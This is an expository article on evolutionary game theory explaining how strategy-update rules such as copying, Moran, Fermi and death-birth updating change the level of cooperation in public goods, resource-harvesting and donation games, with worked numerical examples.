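# Strategy-update rules in evolutionary games and how they change the level of cooperation

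## The two games and what an update rule is

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread or die out in a population whose members repeatedly play the same game. It began in biology in the 1970s, when John Maynard Smith and George Price interpreted payoffs as reproductive success. Animals inherit their strategies, and those whose strategies have higher payoffs leave more offspring. The same mathematics also applies to people, who can change their behaviour within a lifetime. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, call this cultural evolution because successful behaviour spreads through imitation.

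In the textbook chapter *Introduction to evolutionary game theory*, an evolutionary game model has four parts: a population, a game that its members play repeatedly, a procedure that gives players chances to reconsider their strategies, and a decision rule for a player who has that chance. The decision rule, or update rule, determines whether the player changes strategy and to which one. With identical payoffs, one rule can lead to universal defection and another to a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors, though much of the older theory concentrated on payoffs and treated the rule as a detail. Two games are enough to show how the rule has this effect.

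### A public goods game

Five players each hold one unit of money and decide privately whether to put it into a common pool. The pool then triples, and all five share it equally, whether or not they paid in. A player who contributes is a cooperator, and a player who keeps the unit is a defector. Here the group size is n = 5, the multiplier is r = 3 and the cost of contributing is c = 1. With n_C cooperators in the group, a defector earns r c n_C / n and a cooperator earns the same amount minus c (*Public Goods Games on Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks*, 2016). Each contributed unit therefore returns 0.6 to every member, including the contributor.

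| Cooperators among the other four | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Defecting earns a player 0.4 more in every row. In general the difference is c(1 − r/n), which *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) gives as the net cost of contributing, because the player puts in 1 and gets 0.6 of it back. Yet five cooperators earn 2 each, while five defectors earn nothing. The dilemma is this conflict between individual and group interest, and it exists only when r is between 1 and n. If r were above 5, a contributor would get back more than the 1 he put in, so even a selfish player would do better by cooperating.

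A cooperator who stops contributing gains 0.4, because he saves 1 but shrinks his own share by 0.6. Within a group, however, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator, since both take the same share and only the cooperator contributed. The 0.4 is also the average gap between defectors and cooperators in a well-mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone else. If x is the fraction of cooperators in a large population and groups form at random, any player expects 4x cooperators among the other four members, so defectors average 2.4x and cooperators 2.4x − 0.4. When players copy each other, it therefore matters whether they look at the population average or at members of their own group.

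### A harvesting game

The other game concerns a shared, renewable resource, such as a fishery or a forest. Its level R runs from 0 (gone) to 1 (untouched). Without harvesting, it grows logistically at the rate T R (1 − R), where T is the intrinsic growth rate. Growth is slow when almost nothing is left, fastest at R = 1/2, and zero when the resource is full. *Coevolution of Resource and Strategies in Common-Pool Resource Dilemmas* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds N players who each remove a fixed proportion of the current resource, called the extraction rate. Each player earns R times this rate, which is lower for cooperators than for defectors.

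The rates are easiest to handle in normalised form. The normalised rate e_C is what the whole population would take, relative to T, if everyone cooperated, and e_D is the same quantity if everyone defected. By definition e_C lies below 1 and e_D above 1, so a population of cooperators leaves a living resource and a population of defectors exhausts it. With a fraction x of cooperators, growth minus harvest gives

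dR/dt = T R (1 − R − x e_C − (1 − x) e_D).

The running example uses e_C = 0.5 and e_D = 1.5. Tu, Menegazzo and colleagues (2024), in *The role of the Allee effect in common-pool resource and its sustainability*, simulate these rates with N = 200 and T = 2, which makes the individual rates 0.005 and 0.015. *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics* (2026) still defines cooperators as extracting below the regeneration rate and defectors above it, but there the exact rate also depends on whom a player interacts with.

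If strategies are fixed, the total extraction rate in the example is 1.5 − x, so the resource settles at R = x − 0.5 when more than half the players cooperate and disappears otherwise. In general, the resource survives only if the share of cooperators exceeds (e_D − 1)/(e_D − e_C), a threshold that Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023) derive in *Impact of resource availability and conformity effect on sustainability of common-pool resources*. Full cooperation leaves the resource at 0.5, the level at which logistic growth, and so the sustainable harvest, is largest.

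If one cooperator out of 200 defects, his income in normalised units jumps from 0.25 to 0.75. The resource then falls from 0.5 to 0.495, which lowers his income to about 0.74 and each of the others' by 0.0025. Defecting is as clearly tempting as in the public goods game, but there the advantage is always 0.4, whereas here it is R(e_D − e_C), which equals R in the example. It therefore shrinks as the resource runs down and reaches zero when nothing is left.

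### Why payoffs do not settle the outcome

The higher payoff from defecting leads everyone to defect only under certain assumptions about how players revise their strategies. Those assumptions can fail even when every player is trying to earn more.

In an example from the textbook chapter, two people want to meet at one of two restaurants. They earn 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they miss each other. If 80% of a large population initially chooses A, an A-player earns 0.8 on average and a B-player 0.4. Suppose each player looks at a random other person and copies that person only if the other strategy earns more on average. A then spreads until everyone uses it.

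Changing only the rule reverses the outcome. A revising player now tries A once and B once, each time with a fresh random partner, and keeps whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie. The trial of B meets another B-player with probability 0.2 and then pays 2, which is more than A can ever pay. Both trials fail with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and half of these players choose B by coin toss. So 28% of revising players choose B, compared with the 20% who use it now. For any share y of B-players, the proportion choosing B is y + y(1 − y)/2, which exceeds y whenever both strategies are present, so the population ends at B. Players favour what seems to pay under both rules, but the outcomes differ because one rule compares single trials and the other compares population averages.

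A second case is the public goods game with the running parameters and the added option of staying out. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, give non-participants a safe income of 1. Defecting earns the most if most people cooperate, and staying out earns the most if most people defect. If most stay out, the few who play form small groups, in which a contributed unit can return more than one unit to its contributor. When players copy others with higher payoffs, with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, the shares of the three strategies cycle indefinitely. When players instead switch to the best reply to the current population, the oscillations die down and the population settles into a stable mixture of all three strategies. Cooperation survives under both rules, but its level becomes constant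 only under the second.

### The flow equation

To compare rules one needs a common way of turning them into a prediction for x. Take N players, and let one of them at a time, picked at random, reconsider. In each step the number of cooperators rises by one, falls by one or stays put. Write F+ for the probability that it rises and F− for the probability that it falls. Since one player is a fraction 1/N of the population, the expected change in x per step is (F+ − F−)/N. Let one unit of time contain N steps, so that each player reconsiders once on average. Then

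dx/dt = F+ − F−,

the flow into cooperation minus the flow out of it.

This equation describes the expected movement. In a finite population, chance adds random fluctuations, called demographic noise. Traulsen and Hauert derive their size as the square root of (F+ + F−)/N per unit of time. If F+ and F− add up to 0.25 and N is 200, the fluctuations are about 3.5 percentage points. They shrink as N grows, which is why the smooth equation works for large populations.

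The same bookkeeping works for any number of strategies. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) uses a switching rate for every pair of strategies and calls the list of rates a revision protocol, the usual name for an update rule in economics. *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (Falniowski and Pliś, 2025) uses a revision protocol for firms that choose between innovating and keeping an old product. Cooperation and defection need only two numbers. Let p be the probability that a defector with a chance to switch becomes a cooperator, and q the probability of the reverse. Update rules differ only in p and q, and in how a player gets a chance to switch.

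### Copying rules and self-directed rules

Under a copying rule a player can only take over a strategy that someone else is using. For cooperation to gain a player, the one who reconsiders must be a defector, which has probability 1 − x, and the person he looks at must be a cooperator, which has probability x. Only then does p come into play. The reverse switch needs the same kind of unlike pair, so

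F+ = x(1 − x)p and F− = x(1 − x)q, which gives dx/dt = x(1 − x)(p − q).

Both flows are zero at x = 0 and x = 1 for any p and q. Under copying, a population made up only of cooperators stays that way because there is no defector to copy, even though a player who switched to defection would earn 0.4 more.

Under a self-directed rule a player can switch to either strategy without seeing anyone use it. He may work out what the alternative would pay, find his income disappointing, or react to the state of the resource. Now it is enough that the reconsidering player is a defector, or a cooperator, and

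F+ = (1 − x)p and F− = xq, which gives dx/dt = (1 − x)p − xq.

At x = 0 the change is p and at x = 1 it is −q, so the population stays at x = 0 only if p is zero there, and at x = 1 only if q is zero there. If p and q are constant, the flows balance at x = p/(p + q). With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, for example, a quarter of the population cooperates in the long run, whether everyone or no one cooperated at the start. Tu and colleagues' 2024 comparison of rules in the harvesting game includes both forms. The factor x(1 − x) appears in the three rules based on comparing payoffs and is missing from the three under which players respond directly to R.

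Copying and direct rules can move cooperation in the same direction at different speeds. Falniowski and Pliś compare two rules under which players switch only to the strategy with the higher payoff, at a rate equal to the payoff gap. The copying rule also requires them to first meet someone who uses that strategy. In the public goods game, where x is the share of cooperators, copying gives dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x) and the direct rule gives dx/dt = −0.4x. Both rules drive cooperation to zero, but starting from 99% cooperators, copying takes about 11.5 units of time to reduce it to one half, while the direct rule takes 1.7. Copying is slower because its rate includes the factor 1 − x, the share of defectors available to imitate, which is small at first.

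The literature has several names for this division. Mertikopoulos and Viossat call the two kinds imitative and innovative dynamics, Traulsen and Hauert call them non-innovative and innovative, and *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) uses both "direct" and "innovative" for the self-directed kind. The division needs two qualifications.

A state in which everyone chooses the same option can be a rest point under a self-directed rule too. In the restaurant example, a player tries both options himself, but if nobody chooses B, his trial of B always fails and his trial of A always succeeds. So p, read as the chance of moving to B, is zero, and nobody switches to B.

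Copying need not drive the population to a single strategy. The standard result is that it eliminates any strategy that always earns less than some other one. Mertikopoulos and Viossat trace this to the assumption that a player observes one random person. If a player sometimes meets several people and chooses among them in a way that favours rare strategies, two equally paid strategies settle at half and half. A small enough payoff disadvantage for one of them only shifts the balance, so the worse-paid strategy survives under pure imitation, even in a game with just two strategies. In their simplest examples, players imitate success or abandon failure without comparing the two payoffs directly.

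### Rest points, stability and the long run

A rest point is a state that does not change under the equations. It is stable if small disturbances die out. If x is held at 0.8 in the harvesting game, total extraction is 0.7 and the resource has a stable rest point at R = 0.3. At R = 0.4 harvesting exceeds growth and R falls, while at R = 0.2 growth exceeds harvesting and R rises. R = 0 is also a rest point, because a fully depleted resource cannot regrow, but it is unstable, because with this many cooperators even a small remnant recovers.

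A game is bistable if it has two stable outcomes and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. The restaurant game is bistable under copying. If more than one third of players start with B, the population ends up all B, and if fewer than one third do, it ends up all A. When players instead follow the rule of trying each option once, the same payoffs produce only one stable outcome.

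These terms apply to the smooth equation, and we need two others for a finite population. An absorbing state is one that the process can enter but never leave, such as a population of pure defectors under copying. A process with no absorbing state keeps moving, so we describe it by its long-run distribution, the share of time it spends in each state.

The textbook chapter *Learning and Evolutionary Dynamics* applies both update rules to four students who cite either a textbook or a preprint and gain from citing what the others cite. When the students copy each other with some room for error, they always end up unanimous, and if only one starts with the preprint, all four end up citing it with probability 0.166. When each student instead considers what the alternative would earn him, with the same room for error, unanimity never lasts. All four cite the preprint about 29% of the time, all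 four cite the textbook equally often, and they are divided the rest of the time.

Copying in a finite population always ends in an absorbing state, even in games where the smooth equation has a stable mixture. But Traulsen and Hauert point out that in such games the average time to reach that state grows exponentially with N, so in a large population an observer would see the mixture.

Two older concepts, the Nash equilibrium and the evolutionarily stable strategy, are defined only by payoffs, without an update rule. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once everybody uses it, keeps out any small group of newcomers using another strategy. Under the definitions in *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, and every strict Nash equilibrium,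 where a player who switches alone loses, is evolutionarily stable. Universal defection in the public goods game is a strict Nash equilibrium, and therefore also evolutionarily stable. Universal cooperation is neither a Nash equilibrium nor evolutionarily stable, but it is a rest point under copying. *Dynamic Population Games* (2021) notes more generally that the standard copying equation can come to rest at states that are not equilibria of the game.

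Falniowski and Pliś collect the known results for two-strategy games in which players switch only towards the strategy that currently earns more on average. Under such rules, the flow equation leads from any mixed start to an evolutionarily stable state, whether players copy others or decide for themselves. In the public goods game, defectors earn 0.4 more at every x, so p is zero, nobody switches to cooperation, and x falls to zero. In the harvesting game, defectors earn more as long as any resource is left, so x falls until the resource is gone. A rule can therefore sustain cooperation in these two games only if it sometimes lets players switch to a strategy that does not earn more on average. This can happen when players compare themselves with neighbours instead of the average, measure their income against a standard of their own, make mistakes, or respond to the resource instead of payoffs.

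## Copying better-paid players in a well-mixed population

Three payoff-based copying rules are common in the literature: linear pairwise comparison, the Moran rule and the Fermi rule. In a large population, all three follow the copying equation dx/dt = x(1 − x)(p − q) and differ only in how p and q depend on payoffs.

### How the three rules work

Linear pairwise comparison comes from Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, who wanted a rule that needs only local information. At each step one randomly chosen player compares his payoff with that of another randomly chosen player, and switches to the other's strategy with probability

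1/2 + (w/2) × (other's payoff − own payoff)/(largest possible payoff difference).

The selection strength w lies between 0 and 1. If the two players earn the same, the player switches to the other's strategy with probability 1/2. This probability is higher if the other earns more and lower if the other earns less. So a player sometimes adopts a worse-paid strategy, but less often than a better-paid one.

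In the running public goods game the payoff gap is always 0.4, so that is the largest possible difference. A defector who meets a cooperator therefore switches with probability p = 1/2 − w/2, and a cooperator who meets a defector switches with probability q = 1/2 + w/2. This gives dx/dt = −w x(1 − x). With w = 0.4, p is 0.3, q is 0.7, and dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x).

This is the replicator equation for the game. In general, the per-capita growth rate of a strategy's share equals its payoff minus the population average. For cooperators that gives dx/dt = x(π_C − π_average), and because the average is xπ_C + (1 − x)π_D, the right-hand side simplifies to x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D). Changing w only multiplies this by a constant, which changes the speed of the dynamics but not their path.

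The Moran rule is older and comes from population genetics. One individual reproduces, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, and its offspring has the same strategy and replaces a randomly chosen individual. As a model of learning, this means that a random person drops his strategy and picks up one that is doing well somewhere in the population, which requires him to know how everyone is doing. Fitness is usually 1 − w + wπ, a mixture of a baseline of 1 and the payoff π. The number of cooperators rises if the parent is a cooperator and the replaced individual a defector, so F+ = x(1 − x) f_C/f_average, and F− is the same with f_D. The result is

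dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)/f_average.

Theorists call this the adjusted replicator equation. In the public goods game with w = 1/2, fitness is proportional to 1 + π and the average payoff is 2x, so dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x)/(1 + 2x).

Under the Fermi rule a player again compares himself with one other person, but the probability of switching is

1/(1 + exp(−β(other's payoff − own payoff))).

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, take the function from statistical physics, where β is an inverse temperature. With β = 0 the player copies the other with probability 1/2 whatever their payoffs, and as β grows the player comes closer to always choosing the better-paid player's strategy. A defector in the running game copies a cooperator with probability 0.40 when β = 1 and 0.02 when β = 10. The difference p − q equals tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2), where tanh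 is an S-shaped function that is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1.

### Same destination, different speed

When dx/dt = −s x(1 − x) with constant s, the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x) falls by s per unit of time. A drop from 90% cooperators to 10% lowers the odds from 9 to 1/9 and their logarithm by 2 ln 9 = 4.39, so it takes a time of 4.39/s. Under the Moran rule, s changes as cooperation declines, but the time is still easy to find by integration.

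| Rule | dx/dt in the public goods game | Time from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear comparison, w = 0.4 (replicator equation) | −0.4x(1 − x) | 11.0 |
| Moran, w = 1/2 | −0.4x(1 − x)/(1 + 2x) | 22.0 |
| Fermi, β = 1 | −0.197x(1 − x) | 22.3 |
| Fermi, β = 10 | −0.964x(1 − x) | 4.6 |

The Fermi rule with β = 1 takes about twice as long as the replicator equation because it uses the tanh of half the payoff difference, and tanh(u) is close to u for small u. Raising β shortens the time only to a point. Even players who always copy the better-paid person need 4.39 units of time, since a cooperator has to meet a defector before copying one.

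The Moran rule is slow here for a different reason. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, point out that under the adjusted equation a population changes quickly when it does badly and slowly when it does well. The divisor 1 + 2x is 2.8 at 90% cooperators and 1.2 at 10%, so the same payoff gap of 0.4 has less effect when everyone is well off. With other payoffs the Moran rule can be the faster one. In a prisoner's dilemma that Traulsen and colleagues simulated in 2005 with 200 players, it reached universal defection much sooner than linear comparison did.

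All three rules nevertheless lead to the same outcome, because p − q always has the same sign as the payoff difference and is zero exactly when that difference is zero. Under each rule, the rest points are x = 0, x = 1 and any state in which both strategies earn the same payoff, and x moves in the same direction between them.

The three rules also lead to the same outcome when cooperation survives. Hauert and McAvoy let the multiplier depend on the number of contributors, changing linearly from r_1 for a lone contributor to r_n when everyone contributes. Suppose that in the group of five the multiplier falls from 7 to 3 as contributors are added. A lone cooperator then gains by contributing, because he gets back 7/5 of his unit, but in a group of cooperators a defector does better. Cooperators and defectors earn the same when the fraction of cooperators is x = (n − r_1)/(2(r_n − r_1)) = 0.25,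 and all three rules take the population to this fraction from any mixed start.

This agreement relies on the rules differing only in the overall speed of change. It can fail with two interacting populations, because the rules can alter each population's speed by a different factor. The 2005 paper uses a game between males and females in which each side's best strategy keeps changing in response to the other's. The replicator equation predicts endless cycles of constant size, whereas the adjusted equation predicts a spiral into an even mixture of strategies.

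Differences in players' payoffs can keep a population from settling. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (Fu and Ramazi, 2020) models players who may each have their own payoff table and who copy whoever earns most. The population always settles if every table is a prisoner's dilemma, but it may never settle if some players do best by going against the majority. In one example with 100 players, the number of cooperators fluctuates between 37 and 63 indefinitely.

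### A population of twenty

In a small population two things change: the size of the payoff gap, and the certainty of the outcome.

Take N = 20 players, X of them cooperators, with groups of five formed at random. A cooperator finds X − 1 cooperators among the 19 others, so he expects 4(X − 1)/19 in his group. A defector expects 4X/19. Including his own contribution, the cooperator earns 0.6[1 + 4(X − 1)/19] − 1 and the defector 0.6 × 4X/19. X cancels when one subtracts:

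π_C − π_D = 0.6(1 − 4/19) − 1 = −0.526.

The gap is larger than 0.4 because the cooperator is the one person who never benefits from meeting himself. For general values the difference is c[r(N − n)/(n(N − 1)) − 1], so copying favours cooperation only if

r > n(N − 1)/(N − n),

which is 6.33 for groups of 5 in a population of 20. For N = 200 the threshold is 5.10, and for very large N it returns to the familiar r > n.

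Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, obtain the same threshold for the Fermi rule with weak selection and occasional random switches. They also let the multiplier vary in any way with the number of contributors, and find that the threshold depends only on its value in a fully cooperating group. With a constant multiplier, the threshold holds without assuming weak selection, because the payoff gap is the same in every mixed state.

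When r is between 5 and 6.33, self-interest favors contributing but copying favors defecting. At r = 6 each contributed unit returns 1.2 to its contributor, so a player who works out his own payoff should contribute no matter what the others do. But his contribution also gives 1.2 to each of the four others in his group, and in a population of 20 this leaves cooperators 0.05 behind defectors on average. Players who copy those with higher payoffs will therefore stop contributing, even though contributing would raise each player's own payoff. Hauert and McAvoy describe the extreme case, in which the whole population forms one group. Defectors then earn exactly c more than cooperators however large r is, so defection can spread as an act of spite that lowers the defector's own payoff.

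Chance matters as well, because it now helps to decide which of the two absorbing states the population ends in. The probability that a strategy starting with a single player ends up with the whole population is its fixation probability. Traulsen and Hauert derive it as follows. Let φ_j be the probability that j cooperators eventually take over, so φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. From state j the number rises with probability F+, falls with probability F− or stays the same, and φ_j must equal the average of φ over these three possibilities. Rearranging gives

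φ_(j+1) − φ_j = γ_j(φ_j − φ_(j−1)), with γ_j = F−/F+.

So each increment of φ is γ_j times the previous one, and the increments add up to 1. If neither strategy has an advantage, γ_j = 1, so all increments are equal and φ_1 = 1/N, which is 1/20 here.

Under the Fermi rule γ_j = exp(−β(π_C − π_D)). In the public goods game the payoff difference is constant, so the increments form a geometric series and

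φ_1 = (γ − 1)/(γ^N − 1).

With β = 1, γ = e^0.526 = 1.69 and γ^20 is about 37,000, so φ_1, the probability that one cooperator among 19 defectors takes over, is 0.0000186. One defector among 19 cooperators has a 41% chance of taking over, and when he fails it is usually because he copies a cooperator before anyone has copied him. If players switch at random so rarely that each new strategy takes over or dies out before the next random switch, the population spends about 22,000 times as long in universal defection as in universal cooperation.

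A population of 20 that starts with 18 cooperators reaches full cooperation 35% of the time, although under the large-population equation cooperation declines steadily from the same 90% starting share. In a population of 200 that starts with 180 cooperators, the chance is about 3 in 10,000.

The Moran rule gives the same fixation probabilities as the Fermi rule if fitness is an exponential function of payoff, f = exp(wπ), because F−/F+ = f_D/f_C = exp(−w(π_C − π_D)) is then the Fermi ratio with w in place of β. With the usual linear fitness, the probabilities differ. For w = 1/2, the ratio falls from 1.88 with one cooperator to 1.18 with 19, because payoffs grow with the number of cooperators and the payoff gap becomes smaller relative to them. One cooperator takes over about 5 times in 10,000, nearly thirty times as often as under the Fermi rule. In the citation game from *Learning and Evolutionary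 Dynamics*, a lone preprint user's chance of taking over is also higher under the Moran rule, at 0.234 compared with 0.166 under the Fermi rule.

*When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?* (2014) proves that only one pair of rules, one based on fitness and the other on imitation, has the same fixation probabilities for every game and every selection strength. The pair is the exponential Moran rule and the Fermi rule. With any other such pair, the choice of rule changes the fixation probabilities for some games or selection strengths, even in a well-mixed population.

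### The same rules in the harvesting game

The 2024 comparison of rules by Tu and colleagues applies all three copying rules to the harvesting game, where the defectors' advantage is proportional to R. Under linear comparison, the largest possible difference is the one at R = 1, the resource's maximum, and dividing by it gives

dx/dt = −wRx(1 − x).

For the Moran rule, the equation is dx/dt = −wRx(1 − x)(e_D − e_C)/(1 − w + wU), where the numerator uses individual rates and U is the average payoff. For the Fermi rule, it is dx/dt = −x(1 − x) tanh(wR(e_D − e_C)/2), where w takes the place of β. Each equation is solved together with the one for the resource.

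When w is positive, players favour the higher payoff. Full cooperation with R = 0.5 is a rest point, but under linear comparison it is unstable because a small group of defectors grows at the rate 0.5w. The only other rest points are the states with R = 0, for any value of x.

On a graph with x on the horizontal axis and R on the vertical axis, every point on the bottom edge is a rest point, because cooperators and defectors earn the same payoff once the resource is gone, so there is no better-paid player to copy. If something moves x along this edge, nothing pushes it back. If a little resource reappears, it shrinks again when x is below the survival threshold of one half and regrows when x is above it. The population can therefore settle only on the left half of the edge, in states that Tu and colleagues call neutrally stable.

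Cooperators survive there because copying stops once the resource runs out. For example, suppose 90% of players cooperate at first, R starts at 0.4 (the level that 90% would sustain if nobody changed), T = 2 and w = 1. Defectors earn three times as much as cooperators, so cooperators copy them. By the time the share of cooperators falls to one half, R is down to 0.11. From then on, harvesting exceeds growth at any stock, so the resource runs out and the payoff difference fades with it. Copying stops with 38% of players still cooperating, too few to sustain the resource. If 50% had cooperated at first and R had started at 0.5, 31% would remain. Tu, D'Odorico and colleagues (2021), in *The emergence of cooperation from shared goals in the Systemic Sustainability Game*, likewise find that the final share of cooperators depends on the starting values of both x and R.

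In this game, unlike the public goods game, the speed of copying affects the final level of cooperation. With 200 players, payoffs differ by at most 0.01, and the Fermi rule with w = 1 barely responds to so small a gap. Players copy so slowly that the resource adjusts to x throughout its decline, and cooperation stops just below 50% after thousands of units of time. The Moran rule with w = 1/2 ends close to the same point.

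With w = 1, the Moran rule behaves differently because it has no baseline fitness, so only the ratio of incomes matters. Defectors earn three times as much as cooperators, however little of the resource is left. The factor R therefore cancels, giving dx/dt = −x(1 − x)/(1.5 − x), and both cooperation and the resource fall to zero. Some cooperators remain only if players stop responding to income differences once these become tiny in absolute terms.

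### What a negative w means

The 2024 paper reports a more hopeful result for the same three rules, with two stable outcomes. One is a depleted resource with few cooperators, and the other is full cooperation with R = 1 − e_C, which is 0.5 in the running example. The starting point determines which one the population reaches. This result depends on how the rules restrict w, which the paper calls a "greed parameter". The paper lets w range from −1 to 1, but then restricts it to negative values because its subject is sustainability.

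In the original rule, w lay between 0 and 1 and measured how strongly payoffs influence the choice. A negative w reverses the bias, so players tend to copy the person who earns less. With w = −1 and R = 0.5, a defector who meets a cooperator adopts cooperation with probability 0.75, and a cooperator who meets a defector adopts defection with probability 0.25, although defectors earn three times as much. In the public goods game, the same change of sign would make cooperation rise from 10% to 90% as fast as it otherwise falls from 90% to 10%.

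In the harvesting game, cooperation may not spread quickly enough to save the resource. With w = −1 and T = 2, a population that starts with 30% cooperators saves the resource if R starts at 0.34 or higher. With 25% cooperators, R must start at 0.70 or higher, and with 20%, the resource disappears even if it starts untouched. Starting from 25% cooperators and R = 0.5, cooperation rises to about 40% before the resource is gone, then stays at that level.

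So cooperation is sustained under these three rules because w is negative. In the 2021 paper's analysis, which uses the same equation and calls w "selection pressure", depletion is the only stable outcome when w is positive. The 2024 paper concludes that payoff-based copying leads to two regimes while rules that respond to the resource lead to one, but this compares players who dislike high earnings with players who react to scarcity.

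The 2021 paper defends a negative w on the grounds that players who care about their total payoff over the whole game should accept lower earnings now. It lets w vary over time so as to maximise the cumulative payoff. If the game lasts long enough, everyone does earn more when all cooperate than when all defect. But the paper maximises the average payoff of all players, which is what a manager of the resource would want. Even a patient individual has no reason to stop defecting, because a lone defector profits for as long as the others keep cooperating.

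The paper's supplementary analysis also shows that foresight without any common interest preserves the resource, but barely. If each player judges a strategy by its payoff once the resource has settled, the only state in which the resource survives and nobody gains by switching is the one where a single further defection would destroy it. With 200 players and the rates of the running example, that state has 101 cooperators and R = 0.005.

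A common interest is a better justification. If the reward depends on the group's success, a player has a reason to follow those who take less. In the 2021 paper's experiments, one version of the game paid only the group with the larger total harvest, and cooperation was higher in that version. The paper inferred w from such data. Social approval might work in a similar way, when people admire restraint or look down on those who take a lot.

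Even so, a fixed negative w describes such motives awkwardly. The pull towards cooperation in the equation is |w|R, so it is strongest when the resource is plentiful, and the choice becomes random as the resource runs out. People who restrained themselves out of concern for the resource would presumably do the reverse. Disapproval of greed is also easier to express as a penalty subtracted from defectors' payoff, with w left positive. If that penalty does not shrink with the stock, cooperators have the higher payoff once R(e_D − e_C) falls below it. The copying rule then favours cooperation when the resource is low, without anyone having to prefer a smaller income.

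## Copying on a network

In a large well-mixed population, the common copying rules lead to the same outcome at different speeds. When players play with and copy only their neighbours on a network, these rules can lead to opposite outcomes. The usual test case is the donation game. For each neighbour, a cooperator loses c and the neighbour gains b, where b is larger than c. A defector loses nothing and gives nothing. If every player has k neighbours, a cooperator with i cooperating neighbours earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. Contributing in the running public goods game is similar, since the contributor loses 0.4 on balance and each of the four others gains 0.6.

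### Four rules and their thresholds

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) study three update rules in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. Fitness is again 1 − w + wπ. Selection is weak, so w is small and the game is only one of many influences on success.

Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and the neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. Interpreted as learning, a random player drops his strategy and copies a neighbour's. He is more likely to copy neighbours with higher payoffs, but ignores his own payoff. Imitation updating differs only in that the player's own strategy is also a candidate, so he may keep it. Birth-death updating is the Moran rule, except that the offspring replaces a random neighbour of the parent instead of a random member of the population.

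Here, selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator's fixation probability is above 1/N. On a large network, this requires b/c > k under death-birth updating and b/c > k + 2 under imitation updating. Under birth-death updating, no value of b/c is high enough.

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, add pairwise comparison, in which a random player applies the Fermi rule to one random neighbour. This rule has the same effect as birth-death updating, so defectors always win. They also show that the donation game follows dx/dt = αx(1 − x) under all four rules, where the constant α depends on the rule. Cooperation therefore spreads to everyone if α is positive and dies out if it is negative.

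With k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, the rules give these values:

| Rule | Cooperation spreads if | α for k = 4, b/c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | b/c > 4 | +0.67w |
| Imitation | b/c > 6 | −0.43w |
| Pairwise comparison | never | −1.33w |
| Birth-death | never | −2.67w |

### Who competes with whom

Because strategies spread only between neighbours, neighbours tend to share a strategy. Ohtsuki and colleagues measure this with pair approximation, a method that tracks how often neighbours share a strategy and ignores correlations over longer distances. Excluding one neighbour of each, a cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among its remaining k − 1 neighbours than a defector has. This extra cooperating neighbour is worth b, but whether it gives cooperators an advantage depends on who their competitors are.

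Under death-birth updating, two neighbours of an empty place compete to fill it. The previous occupant contributed equally to both, so any difference in the help they receive comes from their other neighbours. The cooperator gains b from his extra cooperating neighbour and loses ck by helping, so his payoff is higher by b − ck. In the example, this is 5 − 4 = 1.

Under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison, the competitors are neighbours of each other. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among his other neighbours, but the defector receives b from the cooperator himself. These two benefits cancel, so the cooperator's payoff is lower by ck, or 4 in the example, however large b is. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) explain in *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* that helping a neighbour raises the chance that this neighbour replaces the helper. The exact condition they find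 for cooperation, −(N − 1)c − b > 0, is the same as in a well-mixed population, and no positive b and c can satisfy it.

Imitation updating involves both kinds of competition, because the neighbours compete with each other, as under death-birth updating, and with the player who is deciding. Counting the pairs of unlike candidates with the same approximation gives a weight of k/(k + 2) to comparisons between two neighbours and 2/(k + 2) to comparisons between the player and a neighbour. For k = 4 the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the cooperator's average lead is (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(−4) = −2/3. Raising b to 6, which is the threshold k + 2, changes the 1 to a 2 and makes the average zero.

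Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, vary the weight individuals give their own strategy when updating, and find that increasing it always hinders cooperation when selection is weak. Beyond a certain weight, cooperation cannot succeed at any ratio of b to c.

A model by Zukewich, described in the 2022 review *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, uses death-birth updating with probability p and birth-death updating otherwise. By the same arithmetic, the cooperator's average lead is p(b − ck) − (1 − p)ck = pb − ck, so cooperation requires b/c > k/p. In the example, more than 80% of updates must follow the death-birth rule.

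### What the thresholds assume

The formulas hold for weak selection on large regular networks, where regular means that everyone has the same number of neighbours.

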